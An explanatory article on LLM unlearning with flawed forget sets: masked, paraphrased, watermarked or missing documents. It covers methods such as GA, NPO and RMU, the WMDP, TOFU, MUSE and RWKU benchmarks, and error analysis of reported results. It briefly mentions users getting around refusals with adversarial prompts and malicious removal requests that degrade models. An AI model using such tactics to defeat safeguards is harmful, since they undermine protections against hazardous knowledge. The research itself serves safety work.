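# Noisy and incomplete forget sets in LLM unlearning: how robust removal is to paraphrased, partial or watermarked data

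## What does a forget set do in unlearning?

Machine unlearning techniques change a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, text or behaviour. In a large language model (LLM), which learns to predict the next word from very large collections of text, unlearning adjusts the weights, the numbers the model acquired in training, without retraining it from scratch. The developer specifies what to remove by supplying a forget set of examples, either documents or questions with their answers. Most methods also use a retain set, made up of examples of what the model should keep.

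Outside benchmarks, the forget set is often an imperfect copy of the unwanted material, although research has mostly assumed a clean and complete one. Passages may be missing, or another model may have reworded them. How much these flaws matter depends on how the unlearning method uses the text.

### Why remove knowledge, and why not retrain

The oldest motive for unlearning is privacy. Language models memorize parts of their training data and can repeat personal details from it. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's Consumer Privacy Act, which give people a right to have their personal data deleted. A second motive is copyright, for which *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites the lawsuits against GitHub and OpenAI. The third is hazardous knowledge. Developers usually train models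 to refuse dangerous requests, but users can get around refusals with adversarial prompts. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model without the knowledge is safer, because a user who gets past its refusals still can't obtain anything useful.

A privacy or copyright request usually concerns particular documents, so the ideal outcome is easy to define as a new model trained on everything except the forget set. Retraining uses the forget set only as a list of exclusions, so its wording doesn't affect the new model, but any copy of a document that the list misses stays in the training data. Zhang and colleagues call retraining the best approach in principle but often intractable in practice. Deadlines make retraining even less practical. Lee and colleagues imagine two people whose GDPR requests arrive 31 days apart. The developer has 30 days to meet each request,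 so it cannot handle both in a single retraining run.

Researchers therefore look for methods that need less computation than retraining but bring the existing model close to the retrained one. This goal suits hazardous knowledge less well, because such knowledge is spread over a whole field and nobody can list every document that contributes to it. The practical test in that case is whether the model can still answer dangerous questions.

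### The objective

Most current methods solve the same kind of optimization problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \gamma\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, D_f for the forget set and D_r for the retain set. The forget loss ℓ_f falls as the model moves away from the forget examples, and the retain loss ℓ_r falls as the model preserves its behaviour on the retain examples. The weight γ ≥ 0 balances the two losses. Other papers use λ or α for this weight.

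This formula doesn't specify the knowledge that should be removed. If the target is everything a model can tell a user about one person, the sentences in D_f are the optimizer's only information about that target, and any wider effect depends on how the weight changes generalize beyond those sentences. Unlearning therefore uses the forget set as training data, which retraining never does, so the set's wording, gaps and mistakes can all affect the result.

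Developers also keep this training short. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (Pal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the forget loss rewards divergence from the original model, so a long run may wreck the model. In one standard set-up, training makes a single pass through the forget set.

### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training raises the probability of each text in the training data. Gradient ascent (GA) runs this process backwards on the forget set. Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, proposed it for language models as simply negating the original training objective. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, the loss that GA minimizes is

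$$\mathcal{L}_{GA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the text y after the prompt x. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the log-probability of a whole text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. A step of GA therefore computes how likely the model finds each token of the forget text in its place, adds up the logarithms, and shifts the weights so that the sum falls.

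Suppose the forget set contains the sentence "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", about an invented author. Gradient ascent (GA) lowers the probability of "Historical" after the words before it. It also lowers the probability of "predominantly" and "genre", because the loss doesn't distinguish tokens that carry the fact from tokens that are only part of the phrasing. Another sentence with the same fact becomes less likely only if the effect of the weight change carries over to it.

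Jang and colleagues decided when to stop unlearning by comparing the forget text with text the model had not seen. According to *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025), a sequence counts as forgotten when its scores for how much an attacker can extract and how much the model has memorized both fall below their averages on a validation corpus.

Stopping GA in time is important because it has no natural end. Zhang and colleagues analyse a simple linear classifier in which the update to the weights for the correct answer is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of that answer. This factor rises from 0.1 at p = 0.9 to 0.99 at p = 0.01, so the updates are largest when the model has in effect forgotten the answer. In their experiments on language models, GA alone soon reduced general performance to zero and the models produced gibberish, a failure they named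 catastrophic collapse.

The usual remedy is to add a retain loss. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested a version called gradient difference, which subtracts the ordinary training loss on the forget set from the same loss on the retain set. It did better than plain gradient ascent, but they judged all their baselines weak.

### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimization (NPO) to slow the collapse. They started from direct preference optimization, a common way of tuning chatbots on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. NPO treats each forget text as a rejected answer and leaves out the preferred one:

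$$\mathcal{L}_{NPO}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. NPO computes the probability of the forget text under both models and lowers the ratio between them. Its gradient is the GA gradient multiplied by a weight for each example:

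$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{ref}^{\beta}}$$

Suppose the original model gave a short answer a probability of 0.8. When unlearning starts, the model being trained gives it the same probability, so W is 1 and the first step of NPO is the same as a step of GA. With β = 1, once the trained model's probability has fallen to 0.2, W is 2 × 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.4.

| Probability of the answer now | GA weight | NPO weight, β = 1 | NPO weight, β = 0.1 |
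|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.78 |

A smaller β makes the weight fade more slowly, and NPO approaches GA as β approaches zero. Lee and colleagues used 0.1, which looks almost the same as GA in the table but differs considerably on longer texts, because a passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 100 tokens drops to 80% of its former probability, the passage becomes about five billion times less likely and W falls to 0.19. For a ten-token answer with the same drop per token, W is still 0.89. The length of the forget texts therefore affects how long NPO keeps lowering their probability.

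Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a logistic regression model, the distance from the starting weights grows linearly with the number of steps under GA but only logarithmically under NPO. NPO's slower movement also makes it somewhat weaker. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that GA had a larger effect on the targeted data. In practice, developers tend to accept the weaker effect to keep the model usable.

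SimNPO, a later variant of NPO, doesn't use the original model as a reference. Instead, it directly penalizes the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Fan and colleagues (2024) argued in *Simplicity Prevails* that comparing every text with the original model biases NPO and limits how well it unlearns. In August 2026, *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* still included SimNPO among the methods it described.

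Although GA, NPO and SimNPO differ, they all use the probability that the model assigns to a forget text's exact tokens in their exact order.

### Representation misdirection

Li and colleagues built representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) to remove a field of knowledge from a language model. As the model processes a text, each of its layers represents each token as a vector of numbers, called an activation or hidden representation. RMU interferes with these vectors at one layer, and its loss does not include the model's output probabilities.

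Before training starts, the method draws a random vector u of length one, whose entries are all positive or zero, and keeps it fixed from then on. It runs a forget text through the model and measures how far the chosen layer's vector for each token lies from c·u, where c is a scaling factor set by the developer. The forget loss is the average squared distance over the L_f tokens of the text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{forget} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t\in x}\left\lVert M_{updated}(t) - c\cdot u\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

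M_updated(t) is the vector that the model being updated produces for token t. The retain loss has the same form, but its target for each token of a retain text is the frozen original model's vector. Li and colleagues found that updating only the chosen layer and the two before it was enough.

Every token in every forget text thus gets the same meaningless target. Li and colleagues' experiments suggested that later layers have difficulty processing large activations from an early layer, so the model becomes incoherent when given similar material. The pull also weakens as a vector nears the target, whereas GA keeps pushing.

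RMU does not train the model to assign low probability to a particular sentence. Li and colleagues wanted it to remove "an entire distribution of hazardous knowledge given limited samples". This gives some reason to expect RMU to be less sensitive to wording than GA or NPO. That needs testing, because the model computes its activations from the exact tokens of the forget text, so rewording the text changes them.

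### WMDP: hazardous knowledge

Nearly all the evidence on flawed forget sets comes from four benchmarks, which differ in the forget sets they supply and in their criteria for forgetting.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), from Li and colleagues, consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. (An earlier release had 4,157, a figure that some papers repeat.) Experts wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge so that the public test would not teach the dangerous knowledge itself. The forget set is separate from the test and consists of scientific papers from PubMed for biology and passages from GitHub for cybersecurity. The retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues did not unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage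 to general ability.

Forget accuracy is the share of questions that the model still answers correctly after unlearning. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores 25%, and a successful method should bring accuracy close to that level. On Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, RMU lowered forget accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2% in biology and from 44.0% to 28.2% in cybersecurity.

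In biology, the forget set and the test are separate but closely related, because the question writers worked from the papers in the forget set. A good score shows that forgetting carries over from scientific prose to multiple-choice questions, but it is weaker evidence that the model has forgotten facts those papers never mention.

Utility is what the model can still do after unlearning. WMDP studies usually measure it as accuracy on MMLU, a test of many academic subjects that also has four options per question. After RMU, Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU accuracy fell from 58.1% to 57.1%, but its accuracy fell sharply on the virology and computer security questions, the subjects closest to the target. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, published in November 2026, still reports WMDP and MMLU accuracy and compares its own method with RMU.

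Papers report the WMDP result differently. Wang and colleagues plot accuracy under the label "unlearn efficacy", so a lower number is better. Pal and colleagues define "unlearning effectiveness" as 100% minus accuracy, so a higher number is better and 75% is perfect. A model that answers 30% of the questions correctly scores 30 in the first paper and 70 in the second. All WMDP figures from here on are forget accuracy.

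### TOFU: invented authors

WMDP has no retrained model for comparison, since nobody can identify all the training data from which a model learned virology. Maini and colleagues avoided this problem by using invented knowledge. For their Task of Fictitious Unlearning (TOFU), GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 fictional authors, each with 20 question-answer pairs. The researchers fine-tuned existing models on all 200 profiles, training them a little further on this material, and then tried to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). A second model, fine-tuned without those authors, serves as the standard for perfect forgetting. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

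Its central measure is the truth ratio. For each question, this is the average probability that the model gives to several wrong answers, divided by the probability it gives to a correct one, after adjusting for length. The correct answer is paraphrased because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact phrasing the model saw, and a method could suppress that phrasing without removing the fact.

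Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the model that never saw the authors. This is a test of whether two sets of numbers could plausibly come from the same distribution. A high value means that the test does not detect a difference between the models, and researchers conventionally require more than 0.05. None of the baselines that Maini and colleagues tried passed that threshold, even when removing only 1% of the authors. Zhang and colleagues later reported that NPO with a retain loss passed it at 10% while keeping most of the model's utility, and that no GA-based method did. Pal and colleagues argue that the measure separates methods poorly once the p-value exceeds 0.1.

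### MUSE: books and news

MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) has two halves, both of which use real prose. The forget set in one half is BBC news articles published after August 2023. In the other half, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is articles from a fan-run wiki about the series. Lee and colleagues chose base models that had not seen the material before. For each half, they fine-tuned one model on the forget and retain sets together and a second on the retain set alone. The second serves as the retrained model.

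Two of the measures use ROUGE-L, a score for how much of one text's wording reappears in the same order in another. For verbatim memorization, the researchers give the model the opening of a forget text and score its continuation against the real one:

$$\text{VerbMem} = \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x\in D_f}\text{ROUGE}\left(f(x_{[:l]}),\; x_{[l+1:]}\right)$$

where f is the model and l the number of tokens in the opening. For knowledge memorization they put questions about the forget texts and score the model's answers against the correct ones. Putting the same kind of question about the retain set gives MUSE's measure of utility.

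Privacy leakage asks whether an outsider could tell that the forget set was ever in the training data. Models usually predict text from their training more easily than comparable text they have not seen, and a membership inference attack exploits the gap. MUSE runs such an attack on the forget texts and on held-out texts of the same type, and summarizes the result as an AUC. This number runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means that the attack does no better than guessing. The measure compares the unlearned model's AUC with the retrained model's:

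$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}(f_{unlearn}) - \text{AUC}(f_{retrain})}{\text{AUC}(f_{retrain})}$$

A value of zero means that the unlearned model leaks no more than the retrained one. A negative value indicates under-unlearning, where the forget texts are still unusually easy for the model to predict. If the value is positive, the model has over-unlearned and the texts have become unusually hard to predict, which also lets an attacker infer that they were singled out. On the news articles, the retrained model's AUC was 0.47 and the original model's was close to 0, which gives the original model a leakage of −99.8%. NPO with an ordinary retain loss over-unlearned, scoring +105.8%, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.97.

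The results for the Harry Potter books show why no single column is enough. In the last row, the retain term keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original model's.

| Model | Verbatim memorization | Knowledge memorization | Privacy leakage | Utility (retain set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0 | 74.5 |
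| GA alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | −25.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with a retain term | 17.0 | 25.0 | −43.5 | 44.6 |

The retrained model was never trained on the novels but still scores 28.9 for knowledge, because it was trained on the wiki articles and ROUGE gives partial credit for shared words. Zero is therefore the wrong goal, and GA reaches it only by producing a model that can't answer anything. NPO with a retain term scores close to the retrained model on both kinds of memorization, but it loses a third of the original model's utility, and most of the privacy leakage remains.

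### RWKU: real people and no forget text

The Real-World Knowledge Unlearning benchmark (RWKU; Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives an unlearning method only the model to change and the name of one of 200 famous people, such as Stephen King. Jin and colleagues supply no training text because the training data of most open models is not available, what a model has learned about a celebrity may come from a great many documents, and giving the model sensitive data a second time could cause a new leak. The methods still need something to train on, so Jin and colleagues had the original model write passages about each person and used those as the forget set.

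The test of forgetting uses 13,131 probes: fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions, and adversarial prompts designed to elicit the answer, for instance by asking in another language. The score is again a form of ROUGE-L, and lower means more forgotten. Another 11,379 probes cover neighbouring facts that the model should keep. After unlearning Stephen King, the model should no longer name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film. General utility is again measured by accuracy on MMLU, along with tests of reasoning, truthfulness, factual recall and fluency.

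Of the four, only RWKU includes producing the forget text as part of the task. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that real-world unlearning poses two major challenges, finding a forget set and then running an effective unlearning routine, and that TOFU addresses only the second because it supplies the exact forget set.

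## How can a forget set be flawed, and how has this been tested?

A forget set can be flawed in the wording of its texts or in the material it covers.

### Flaws in the wording

Some documents reach the developer with words missing. For example, a company that wants a leaked memo removed from a model may be willing to share only a redacted copy. Researchers simulate this by masking, which hides some of the tokens in each forget text. Wang and colleagues point out that WMDP itself provides only fragments of each article.

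Other forget texts are complete but reworded, often because the developer doesn't have the original. For example, a developer who wants a model to forget how to pick a certain lock, but doesn't know which web pages taught it, can ask a language model to write lock-picking instructions and use those as the forget set. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) proposes generating textbook-style forget sets this way, because expert-made sets take a lot of labour and are hard to extend to new subjects. In *From Domains to Instances* (2026), a synthetic forget set for biology scored better than the official WMDP set on measures of relevance and diversity, with 9,196 chunks of text instead of 24,453.

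Rewriting can also add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in word choice that identifies text as machine-written. Some providers build watermarks into their models' output. If a developer uses such a model to paraphrase private letters, the paraphrases will contain a pattern that was not in the originals.

### Flaws in coverage

A forget set may also lack whole documents. If a songwriter asks a developer to stop a model from reproducing a song, the training data may contain the lyrics in many documents besides the official lyrics pages. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) found matching fragments of "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in one training corpus. They give examples of the lyrics appearing in a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. A developer who searched only for lyrics pages would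 miss most of these copies.

Missing documents do less harm if the remaining ones contain the same information. A forget set has a more basic gap when the model has memorized a fact that appears nowhere in the set. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, describe a person who discovers that a model can output some of their personal details and asks for those details to be removed. Because the person can't see what the model has memorized, they might list their address and employer but leave out a phone number that it has also memorized.

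The same list could include the name of a school that the model never learned. An unlearning method trains on every example it receives, so it would change the weights even though there is nothing to remove. Kim and colleagues use the term forget-set misalignment for both kinds of mismatch between the forget set and what the model has memorized.

Finally, someone may tamper with forget data on purpose, and malicious removal requests can damage a model broadly instead of removing particular knowledge.

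### Rewording the questions is a different problem

All of these flaws are in the data the developer uses for unlearning. A separate problem, form dependence, can arise even with a perfect forget set, when people reword their questions to the model after unlearning. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) gives the example of a model that has unlearned Stephen King's year of birth from question-answer pairs. It may no longer answer "When was Stephen King born?" but still fill in the year in a sentence with a blank, or pick it from a list of options.

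An experiment on flawed forget data changes the training texts and keeps the test fixed, while an experiment on form dependence does the reverse. The two problems are easy to confuse because both involve paraphrases and researchers describe both as questions of robustness. A method could pass one kind of test and fail the other. For example, even if unlearning works as well with paraphrased articles as with the originals, the model may still reveal the same facts when a user asks about them in a new way.

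### The first study of noisy forget sets

Wang and colleagues presented the first systematic study of flawed forget data at a security workshop in October 2025. They covered the three flaws in wording. They replaced the forget set D_f in the standard objective with a noisy version, D_f′, and kept the retain set and test questions the same in every run.

The masked version hides 30% of the tokens in each text, chosen uniformly at random. Real redaction usually removes names and figures, whereas random masking leaves most of the important words in place, and a term that occurs several times in a document is likely to remain visible at least once.

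For the rewritten version, the original model paraphrased each forget text before unlearning began. Its instructions were to keep the original meaning, improve clarity, coherence and conciseness, sound natural and fluent, and add no new information. Because the model was given the full text, this is an easier case than the lock-picking example, in which the developer starts with only a topic.

To make the watermarked versions, Wang and colleagues had a model do the same rewriting with one of two watermarks switched on. KGW adds a bonus to the scores of a changing part of the vocabulary each time the model chooses a token, and they set this bonus, the watermark's strength, to 2. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, picks each token through a knockout tournament between candidates, which they ran with four rounds. Since these texts are both rewritten and watermarked, comparing them with the texts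 that were only rewritten, not with the originals, best isolates the effect of a watermark.

On WMDP, Wang and colleagues removed biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B-beta. Their main comparison there uses RMU, trained on 800 512-token passages, but they also report some results for NPO. On the Harry Potter half of MUSE, they applied NPO to ICLM-7B. NPO removed almost all verbatim memorization with every version of the forget set.

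### Results for RMU on WMDP

The table gives the main WMDP results. The number of correct answers is calculated from the reported percentages.

| Forget data | Forget accuracy | Correct answers out of 1,273 | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.9% | 813 | 58.1% |
| Clean | 32.3% | 411 | 56.9% |
| 30% masked | 33.8% | 430–431 | 56.3% |
| Rewritten | 31.4% | 400 | 56.8% |
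| Rewritten with KGW | 31.3% | 399 | 56.9% |
| Rewritten with SynthID | 32.2% | 410 | 56.8% |

Unlearning with each of the five forget sets roughly halved the model's accuracy on the biology questions and lowered its MMLU score by less than two points. The masked set did slightly worse than the clean one, and the other three flawed sets did slightly better. Wang and colleagues conclude from these and their other results that unlearning is generally robust to noisy forget sets.

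Wang and colleagues tested a range of masking levels and chose 30% because it was about the highest that didn't noticeably weaken forgetting. They set the watermarks to strengths that kept the text readable, and stronger watermarks reduced forgetting. The table therefore shows only that unlearning tolerates mild forms of each flaw.

### How much the small differences mean

Even if two models know equally much, their scores will differ somewhat by chance, because any test is only a sample of the questions that someone could have asked. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is

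$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies this formula to a programming test with 164 problems and gets 4 percentage points for a model that solves half of them. WMDP's biology section has 1,273 questions, according to both *RippleBench* (2025) and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Five of the six percentages in Wang and colleagues' table fit that total, since each matches a whole number of correct answers to two decimal places. The sixth, the masked score, falls between 430 and 431 correct answers.

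For the model unlearned with clean data, the calculation gives

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.323 \times 0.677}{1273}} \approx 0.013$$

or 1.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far in each direction, from roughly 29.7% to 34.9%, and all four flawed forget sets scored within that range. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives intervals of a similar size for other models on the same questions, between 1.8 and 2.3 points either way.

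This calculation is too cautious for comparing two models on the same test, because a hard question tends to be hard for both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing them question by question. If b is the number of questions that only the first model answers correctly and c the number that only the second does, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

$$SE_{paired} = \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

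Wang and colleagues don't report b and c, but they report that the questions missed after unlearning with flawed data overlap by more than 93% with those missed after unlearning with clean data. If the overlap were exactly 93%, the clean and masked models would disagree on about 62 questions, and the standard error would be about 0.6 points. A higher overlap would make the standard error smaller.

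By this stricter standard, the 1.5-point gap between masked and clean data is about two and a half standard errors, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain it. The gaps for rewriting and KGW are each just under one point, or about one and a half standard errors, and could easily be due to chance. The gap for SynthID is a difference of one question.

Unlearning results also vary from run to run, for instance because the forget texts come in a different order, and the paired calculation doesn't account for this. Wang and colleagues report no repeat runs. Pal and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Wang's paper, used the same model, method and test with randomly chosen parts of the forget set. Across five trials, the standard deviation was 1.3 points with 10% of the set and 1.8 points with 5%. Some of that spread comes from drawing different documents each time, so it probably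 overstates how much identical runs would vary. But if single runs vary by close to 1.3 points, two runs will typically differ by almost 2 points, which is more than the effect of masking.

For the full, clean forget set, Pal and colleagues' figures imply a forget accuracy of 30.5%, while Wang and colleagues report 32.3%. This 1.8-point gap is larger than any gap between clean and flawed data in Wang and colleagues' table. It may come from the training settings, which can matter as much as the forget data. Wang and colleagues searched a range of learning rates and retain weights for RMU. They state that they used one configuration for every type of forget data on MUSE, but do not say this for WMDP.

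Repeating the unlearning step from one starting model might not be enough either. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained 75 copies of each of their image classifiers from different random starting points and ran unlearning ten times on each copy. For most methods, the results varied more between copies than between repeats on the same copy. Further experiments also found the problem in language models. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) repeated its experiments on a small language model with four random seeds, and the results diverged further as unlearning went on.

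The main result holds despite this uncertainty. Guessing would score 25%, so the original model was 38.9 points above chance. Unlearning removed 81% of that margin with clean data, 77% with masked data and 84% with the KGW texts. A flaw that made the forget set useless would have left accuracy near 64%, and one that halved its effect would have left it near 48%. The results in the table rule out losses that large at the settings tested, but they are too uncertain to show whether a flaw changes accuracy by a point or two.

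The test also has a weakness that more runs wouldn't fix. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, and that three language models shown only the answer options scored between 50% and 55%. A model with no relevant knowledge could therefore score well above 25%. Wang and colleagues' unlearned models score far below 46%, which suggests that they have lost more than the targeted facts and can no longer use even these cues. When Wang and colleagues gave them the opening of a biology passage, the models produced strings of symbols. If every forget set disrupts the model this thoroughly on biological text, the overall score may not show which facts a flawed set would have failed to remove.

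Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few kinds of flaw and two unlearning methods. They leave open whether the results extend to deliberately corrupted data or to other techniques, such as editing individual neurons. They also kept the list of documents fixed and changed only the text inside each one, so their results don't apply to people who can't list every relevant document, such as a songwriter whose lyrics are scattered across the web or someone who can't tell what the model has learned about them.

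## How much of the text can be missing?

A forget set can be missing words within documents or whole documents. Experiments on WMDP suggest that unlearning still works when a surprising amount of either is missing, but the reasons for this make the result less reassuring than it seems.

### Gaps inside documents

Before settling on 30% masking, Wang and colleagues tried levels from 0% to 90% on the biology texts. Up to about 30%, forgetting hardly changed with either RMU or NPO. Beyond that, MMLU accuracy rose slightly, but forget accuracy rose noticeably, so the model kept more of the knowledge.

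These results appear in a graph, with exact figures only for RMU at 30%, so the curve shows roughly where the decline begins but not how steep it is.

Wang and colleagues suggest that MMLU accuracy rises because heavily masked text removes less of the specific knowledge, and so does less damage to neighbouring knowledge. The rise doesn't mean that a forget set with more gaps is better. NPO did a lot of this damage with clean data. It brought forget accuracy down to 26.0%, close to guessing, but also lowered MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 44.4%, while RMU kept MMLU accuracy at 56.9%.

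### Why random gaps do little harm

Random masking hides individual tokens, but a term disappears from a document only when every mention of it is damaged. Suppose a name is three tokens long and each token has a probability m of being hidden, independently of the others. One mention survives intact with probability (1 − m)³. If the document has k mentions, the probability that at least one survives is

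$$P = 1 - \left(1 - (1-m)^3\right)^k$$

At 30% masking, a single mention survives with probability 0.7³, or 0.34. With five mentions, at least one survives with probability 1 − 0.66⁵, or 0.88. At 90% masking, these probabilities are 0.001 and 0.005.

| Tokens hidden | One mention | At least one of 5 | At least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.34 | 0.88 | over 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
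| 70% | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.02 |

If dozens of articles discuss a pathogen, its name will therefore stay visible somewhere in the forget set until masking is very heavy. This is only a rough model of what the unlearning method needs, since even two of a name's three tokens may have some effect.

Masking leaves whole sentences intact much less often than names. A 20-token sentence survives 30% masking with probability 0.7²⁰, or about 1 in 1,250, so the masked forget set contained almost no complete statements of fact. Forgetting on WMDP still barely changed, which suggests that it doesn't depend on intact sentences.

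### Redacted files are different

A person who redacts a file hides the same names and figures wherever they occur. If a 512-token passage mentions a three-token name five times, those mentions total 15 tokens, or about 3% of the passage. Redacting them hides about a tenth as much text as 30% random masking does, but it removes every mention, however often the document repeats the name.

Wang and colleagues didn't test this kind of gap, and later work on individual tokens suggests that it would do more harm. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) separates the "forget-specific" tokens in a forget set, such as names, dates, quantities and rare identifiers, from "structural" ones, such as function words, punctuation and generic phrases. Applying the forget loss to forget-specific tokens removes the targeted information, while applying it to structural tokens can damage the model's general language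 ability. Redaction takes out the forget-specific tokens and leaves the structural ones. If this division is right, unlearning with a redacted memo could remove little of the secret and still make the model worse.

*Unlearning What Matters* (2026) similarly criticizes most methods for unlearning with complete documents, because they give a comma the same weight as a word that carries the target knowledge. It proposes updating the model only on the tokens whose predictions depend most on that knowledge. A redacted file would contain few of those tokens, so a company can't use the 30% threshold to decide how much of a document it can safely black out.

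### Missing documents

In April 2025, Pal and colleagues asked how many documents in a forget set are needed for unlearning. They call a small subset that works as well as the full set a coreset, a term from research on selecting training data. WMDP supplies about 25,000 articles, but the standard RMU set-up uses only the first 600, which Pal and colleagues treated as the full forget set. A random 5% of that set is 30 articles, and 1% is six.

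The table shows their WMDP results converted to forget accuracy. For random subsets, it gives the mean and standard deviation over five trials, each with a different draw of articles.

| Subject and method | Before | Full set | Random 10% | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, RMU | 64.7% | 30.5% | 27.6% ± 1.3 | 28.0% ± 1.8 |
| Biology, NPO | 64.7% | 25.9% | 25.5% ± 1.2 | 27.5% ± 1.2 |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 44.5% | 26.4% | 26.0% ± 0.7 | 26.7% ± 0.8 |
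| Cybersecurity, NPO | 44.5% | 31.8% | 31.8% ± 2.7 | 32.8% ± 4.2 |

Unlearning with 30 articles removed about as much as unlearning with 600 in every row. For RMU in biology, the smaller set seems to have removed slightly more, but MMLU accuracy was also slightly lower (56.7% against 57.5%), and Pal and colleagues report no spread for the full set. This result therefore doesn't show that fewer documents work better.

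The small subsets needed many more passes than the single one RMU normally makes through the 600 articles. Pal and colleagues used 10 passes for 60 articles, 20 for 30 and 100 for six, so the model processed 600 articles' worth of text each time. With six articles, RMU needed more than 70 passes to match the full set, while NPO needed about 5% of the articles to get a similar result. A small forget set reduces the work of collecting documents but not the computation. A developer who keeps the usual single pass may wrongly blame the number of documents for a failure caused by too little training.

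Averages over random draws also don't show some of the risk, because a developer normally has only one forget set. For NPO in cybersecurity, a draw one standard deviation worse than average would leave forget accuracy at 37%, and the improvement would be more than a third smaller than with an average draw.

Random sampling is also an easier test than most real gaps. Thirty articles drawn at random from 600 will probably touch on most of the main topics, but thirty that a developer happens to find may all come from one journal or deal with one organism. Pal and colleagues didn't test subsets with a whole topic missing.

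### Choosing documents carefully

If some documents matter more than others, a good selection should beat a random one. Pal and colleagues tried three existing ways of choosing:

- GraNd ranks texts by how strongly each one would change the weights during unlearning.
- Moderate groups texts by the model's internal representations and picks those at a typical distance from the centre of their group.
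- Min-K% Prob favours texts that the model seems to have memorized, judging by the probability of their least likely tokens.

With RMU and 5% of the biology articles, these three methods gave forget accuracies of 27.4%, 26.2% and 30.5%, compared with 28.0% for random selection. Most of the differences between careful and random selection were no larger than the variation between random draws. The clearest exception was GraNd with NPO in biology, which reached 24.8% with 5% of the articles, compared with 27.5% for random selection, and also preserved more MMLU accuracy.

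### On news articles, the match is uneven

MUSE tests more than question answering, and its results depend on the measure. Small subsets did well on the Harry Potter books, where NPO removed all verbatim memorization with 5% or 10% of the forget set, as it did with the full set. RMU preserved more utility with a random 5% than with the full set (54.6 against 40.3).

NPO's results on the BBC articles are less tidy:

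| Model | Verbatim memorization | Knowledge memorization | Privacy leakage | Utility (retain set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.3 | 62.9 | −98.7 | 54.3 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.3 | 0 | 53.8 |
| NPO, full set | 0.0 | 48.0 | +107.4 | 37.9 |
| NPO, random 10% | 20.5 | 42.3 | −99.6 | 38.5 |
| NPO, random 5% | 7.4 | 34.3 | −76.4 | 32.8 |

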